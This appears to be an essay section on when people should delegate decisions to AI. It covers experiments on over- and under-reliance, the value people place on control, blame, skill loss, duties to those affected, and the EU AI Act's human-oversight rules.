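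When players were asked which form of AI help they liked best, 44% chose the adviser and 19% chose the delegate, but groups gained significantly more in total only when they had access to the delegate. Players with an adviser or a coach often changed or ignored the AI's suggestions, even though its offers created more joint value than people's offers in every game.

Players lost value through how they used the advice, not by preferring the adviser, since they could have copied every suggestion. But an individual player had less to gain from delegating than the group did. Players who acted without help earned 21.6% more when others delegated, while there was only suggestive evidence that the delegating players gained. The game was also artificial, and Zhu and colleagues note that the pattern may not hold in other kinds of bargaining.

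Experiments with professionals have found errors in both directions. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a field experiment with 758 management consultants, which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran in 2023 and published in 2026. GPT-4 made the consultants faster and improved their work on tasks within its abilities. On a task chosen because the model would do it badly, consultants using it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. Judged by outcomes, they relied on it too much, but they had little warning because the tasks it could and couldn't do looked about equally hard.

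Doctors in a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, also cited in the update, made the opposite error. Fifty physicians diagnosed written cases, and half of the physicians had access to GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, but the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had access missed most of the possible gain. However, no patient's health depended on their answers, and the researchers had written the model's prompt with care. If models improve faster than doctors' willingness to accept their advice, this kind of under-reliance will become more harmful.

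Not everyone is reluctant to delegate at work. The developers whom He and colleagues followed came to leave most of their code changes to AI. This is better evidence of what professionals do with recent models than any laboratory game, but it doesn't show whether they delegated the right amount, because nobody knows how the same changes would have turned out if the developers had written them by hand. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) points to a different gap in the experiments, most of which study a person who makes the decision herself, with AI assistance, on a task the researchers chose.

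## Can it be rational to refuse a better machine?

If a machine is at least as likely to succeed as the operator and takes her no more effort, the expected-value rule favours delegating, however risk-averse she is. Refusing can then be rational only if she cares about something besides the result and the effort.

Some of the students who searched photographs for camouflaged soldiers and bet on their own answers told Dzindolet and colleagues that switching to the detector would gain them nothing. Others wanted to stay in control or felt they ought to earn the reward themselves. The first reason is a claim about payoffs, and it was wrong for students who had just learned that the detector made far fewer errors. The other two can hold however accurate the detector is, since a student who wants to earn her coupons herself can't do that by relying on it.

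Consumers resist some products for a similar reason. *Man Versus Machine* found that people who strongly identify with a social category resist automated features that make it harder to credit the results to themselves. A keen baker, for example, may not want a machine that kneads and bakes the loaf. Her refusal makes sense if she bakes for pleasure. The reason is weaker at work, because an inspector's pride in reading an X-ray herself does not make the pipe safer.

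### Deciding for oneself

Economists have measured how much people will pay to keep control of a decision. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let people bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly, and separately asked how likely they thought each was to succeed. Given those beliefs, participants would have maximized their expected earnings by betting on themselves in 56.4% of the decisions. They bet on themselves in 64.9%, and gave up an average of 8% to 15% of their expected earnings to keep control. Because the comparison uses people's own beliefs, overconfidence alone doesn't explain the difference. A student who gives up 50 cents of an expected $4.50 by rejecting the detector loses 11%, which is within that range.

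The partner in that experiment was a person, and people may have reasons to withhold control from another person that don't apply to a machine. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) tested three motives in France and Japan: independence from others, power and self-reliance. Participants in both countries valued control for its own sake, but self-reliance was the only significant motive. This suggests the preference would extend to machines, since someone who depends on a program isn't relying on herself either.

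Refusing a better machine is easiest to defend for the large choices in a person's life. Someone who let a program pick her career, friends and home might get better ones than she would have chosen, but she would have had little part in shaping her own life.

But some of the value people seem to place on deciding for themselves may come from a mistake about probability. Sloof and von Siemens (2017) found that people would pay for the right to make a completely uninformed decision. They paid more if they believed that deciding for themselves made their preferred outcome more likely, which it could not do.

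A little control may also be enough to make people accept a better machine. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* suggests that people want authorship of a result, which would explain why they reject far better algorithms unless they can slightly affect the outcome. An operator with that preference could adjust the machine's forecast a little and keep most of its accuracy, so she would have little reason to refuse it outright.

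In the bargaining games described earlier, players who preferred the adviser to the delegate often said they wanted to stay in control, while some who rejected AI help altogether said they didn't trust it. Zhu and colleagues interpret both reasons as signs of algorithm aversion. That seems hasty, because evidence about the AI's performance could change the mind of a player who distrusts it, but a player who wants control may already agree that the AI bargains better.

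### When deciding matters more than deciding well

The philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test for when a person should let another's judgement replace her own. According to his *normal justification thesis*, from *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), an authority is normally legitimate for her if she would act better on the reasons that already apply to her by following its directives than by working out those reasons herself. He added an *independence condition*: the thesis applies only where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself.

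Raz was writing about authorities such as governments, which claim a right to be obeyed. His test can still apply to a weld-reading program, where no such right is involved, because it concerns the reasons of the person who follows. The inspector's main reason for reading an X-ray is to find cracks, and it doesn't matter who finds them. If the program finds them better, she should follow it. But many people would think the choice of a husband was still theirs to make, even if a program could predict happier marriages than people arrange for themselves.

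Raz also held that a legitimate directive should replace a person's own reasoning instead of being weighed alongside it. In the parts factory, replacing the inspector's verdicts with the machine's would lose the gain from combining them. The inspector can avoid this by applying the test to whole procedures. If rejecting parts only when both she and the machine flag them works better than following either alone, she should follow that rule.

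A bigger difficulty is that the independence condition doesn't settle which decisions people should make for themselves. Two patients may agree on how accurate a program is at choosing cancer treatments and still disagree about whether to let it choose theirs.

### A cost or a limit?

One way to include the wish to decide is to count its loss as a cost of delegating. Let $v$ be what the software engineer loses by not doing the work herself. The delegation threshold then becomes

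$$p > q - \frac{e-c-v}{r+h}$$

Suppose she succeeds 95% of the time. As before, a feature is worth 100, writing it costs her 40, and delegating it costs 10. If $v$ is 40 and a failure does no further harm, the threshold is 1.05, so she should refuse even a perfect agent. If a failure does further harm of 900, the threshold falls to 0.96. A fixed preference for doing the work can therefore justify refusing a much better machine when the stakes are low, but only a slightly better one when they are high.

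A large enough $v$ makes any refusal rational, so researchers who infer $v$ from the refusal itself can never find under-reliance. They need other evidence, such as what the operator pays for control in similar choices. They should also check that she still wants control once she understands the odds. People who pay for a useless right to decide because they think it improves their chances would fail that check.

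The other way is to set a rule that certain decisions stay with people, however accurate machines become. A country might let only judges impose prison sentences, for example. This prevents people from inventing a convenient value of $v$, but it does more harm as machines improve. Suppose judges would wrongly jail 100 of 1,000 defendants and a program would wrongly jail 60, with no difference in other errors. Keeping the decision with judges then means wrongly jailing 40 more people. If the program improves and would wrongly jail only ten, the difference becomes 90. Someone who would keep the rule when the difference is 40 but drop it at 90 is treating human judgement as a large but finite benefit.

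### Responsibility and blame

Operators may also refuse a machine because they will have to answer for what it does. Suppose a doctor misses 5 tumours in 100 and a program misses 3, but her hospital blames her twice as much for the program's misses as for her own. Delegating would then bring her as much blame as 6 misses of her own, instead of 5, so she has a selfish reason to refuse. If she does, two more tumours in every 100 will be missed.

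Blame can also push people to rely too much on an algorithm. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a decision-maker who suffers an extra private loss if she goes against an algorithm's advice and is wrong. A judge, for example, might fear the reaction if she releases someone the algorithm recommended jailing and that person commits a crime.

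Let $c_I$ be the harm of jailing someone who would have caused no trouble, and $c_{II}$ the harm of releasing someone who commits a crime or fails to appear. A judge who considers only these harms should release a defendant when the risk of trouble is at most

$$\frac{c_I}{c_I + c_{II}}$$

If the algorithm recommends jail, and a bad release would add a private loss of $\Delta$, she releases only when the risk is at most

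$$\frac{c_I}{c_I + c_{II} + \Delta}$$

With $c_I = 1$, $c_{II} = 3$ and $\Delta = 6$, her limit falls from 25% to 10%. Suppose that after considering the advice she puts a defendant's risk at 15%. Jailing him has an expected harm of 0.85 and releasing him 0.45, but she jails him because her own expected loss from releasing him is 1.35. She relies on the algorithm more than the public's payoffs justify, although her choice is rational given her own.

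McLaughlin and Spiess recommend that if judges hesitate to overrule a "jail" recommendation, the algorithm should make it less often. The algorithm could also output "don't know" in uncertain cases. The judge would then know that the risk is intermediate and would not have to fear contradicting a recommendation. Another remedy, which they do not model, is to change how blame is assigned. If the hospital judged the doctor by whether delegating was sensible, she would lose her reason to refuse the program.

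A less selfish argument for refusing a better machine is that someone should be able to explain and correct a decision. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) points out that nobody can specify every contingency in advance, so much depends on who has the right to adapt when something unexpected happens. That is a good reason to keep the power to intervene, but it doesn't require the operator to do the task, since a factory owner, for example, is already responsible for machines she doesn't operate.

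Keeping a formal right to approve may not be enough either. *Behavioural feasible set* warns that a system that chooses which options to present and how to frame the trade-offs can gain real authority even though managers still sign off. A manager who picks from a program's shortlist of three candidates is responsible for the appointment but may know nothing about the 200 applicants the program rejected.

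### Losing the skill

An operator who delegates a task for years may lose the ability to do it. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* cites a 2025 survey in which knowledge workers with more confidence in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. This is weak evidence of lost skill, because the effort was self-reported and people delegate partly to save effort.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published more direct evidence in 2025, from four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the procedures before and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so differences between the two groups of patients may explain part of the drop.

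Losing a skill matters most if the operator sometimes has to take over. Suppose an inspector has 1,000 images to read each year, and a program that can read them is unavailable for 50. The program misreads 2% of images. She misreads 5% when in practice and 25% when out of practice, and reading 100 images a year is enough to keep her in practice.

| Policy | Errors per year |
|---|---|
| Read every image herself | 50 |
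| Delegate whenever the program is available | 31.5 |
| Delegate, but keep 100 images for practice | 24.5 |
| Delegate, and practise on 100 old images | 21.5 |

Refusing the program is the worst of these policies, so the risk of losing skill is a reason to practise but not, by itself, to refuse. The last policy takes extra time, but pilots already practise rare emergencies in simulators for a similar reason. The inspector should also commit in advance to practising. Delegating any one image reduces her skill by almost nothing, so if she decides image by image, she may never find a reason to inspect one herself.

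A skilled operator can also judge the machine better. As the example of the analyst showed, the fewer failures her checks catch, the more reliable a machine has to be before it is worth delegating to. If every inspector loses the ability to read welds, a factory may not notice when an update makes its program worse.

The need to stay in practice is a reason to refuse a better machine only while people still need the skill. Few people practise long division in case their calculators fail, because calculators are cheap, reliable and easy to test. Operators have much less reason to stay in practice when others can test the machine independently and it has a good backup.

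### Duties to the people affected

Many decisions mainly affect someone other than the operator. A doctor may refuse an accurate program when diagnosing herself, but her wish to decide is a poor reason to give a patient a worse diagnosis. Pride and self-reliance are also weak reasons to refuse a better machine when other people bear the consequences.

But the people affected may want a human to decide. A defendant may know something that isn't in any database and want to explain it to someone who can respond and change the decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are narrow, but they include the person's explicit consent.

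The legal scholar Orly Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, argues that the law should also recognise the opposite claim, a right to demand AI where it outperforms people, along with a duty to use it, which would sometimes mean prohibiting human intervention. She thinks that in public debate, people judge machines by their absolute failures without asking how often humans fail. She would compare the two on performance, access, explainability, how easily failures can be traced, prospects for improvement and liability.

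Lobel cites experiments in which patients would forgo better health care to have a human decide, and treats this choice as irrational. That judgment is too strong if a patient understands what she is giving up and the choice affects only her. Lobel's case is much stronger when an operator makes the choice for others. A hospital that rejects a better program without asking its patients needs a reason they could accept.

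One of Lobel's main examples is flying. Aircraft may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and they use autopilot. This shows that regulators will require automation for safety, but it is a weak precedent for excluding people, since the pilots remain in the cockpit and can take over. She also cites the US road-safety agency's figure that human error is responsible for 94% of serious crashes. The agency warned against concluding from this figure that human error caused those crashes. The figure also doesn't show how many crashes automated cars would prevent, because they may make their own errors.

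Lobel is right to separate whether a machine is safe from who will lose their job. In 2023 and 2024, California's governor vetoed bills that would have required human operators in self-driving trucks. If a human override makes the trucks less safe, as Lobel believes, requiring one would protect drivers' incomes but put people on the road at greater risk. The state could help drivers directly instead.

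A duty to automate is most plausible when people agree on what a good result is and can measure it, as in finding tumours in scans. It is less plausible for bail or sentencing. People disagree about how to weigh punishment, mercy and public safety, and the risk-assessment program in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment was right only about 66% of the time.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as certain systems used in hiring, education or law enforcement. Under the current text, which appears on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to:

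- understand its capacities and limits and monitor its operation
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

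Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to make or approve each decision. An overseer who can stop a system may let it handle thousands of cases on its own, although other laws, including the data protection rule above, may restrict this. The article addresses the risk of relying on a system too much but not the risk of relying on it too little. It therefore allows an overseer to override a system that is usually better than she is, even if this makes the decisions worse.

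These requirements do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into regulated products. The dates come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026. Its preamble says that delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

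### What people want to keep

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* reports an April to July 2026 survey of 289 US adults who had used AI. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each person rated one randomly chosen task from each area. They said how much of the task they would want an AI system to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all), if it could do the whole task.

| Area | Average | None of it | All of it |
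|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |
| All nine areas | 2.06 | 16.0% | 15.0% |

Trust in the AI was the strongest predictor of how much people wanted to delegate. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with a preference for delegation about 0.47 points higher. People who worried that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling wanted to delegate less, even after the analysis accounted for trust, but the effect was small, at about 0.08 points for each point of worry. This is some evidence that people care about more than the quality of the result. How much people thought a task affected their identity, or the well-being of people they cared about, made no significant difference.

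The survey doesn't show how many people would refuse a better machine, because its questions didn't specify whether the AI would do the task better than the participant could. Someone who wants no AI help with emotional distress may value human company, or may expect the AI to give bad advice. The tasks were also hypothetical, and most participants already knew a good deal about AI.

Participants who wanted at least some AI involvement also described how the AI should work. The paper concludes that they often preferred "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps the final say. One participant wanted an AI to arrange appointments but ask for approval before confirming them. But only 8.8% of the usable answers explicitly mentioned keeping control, such as by reviewing or approving the AI's work. In 66.2% of answers, participants wanted the AI to help or work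 alongside them, and in 48.0% they wanted it to carry out the task itself. About a quarter of answers included both.
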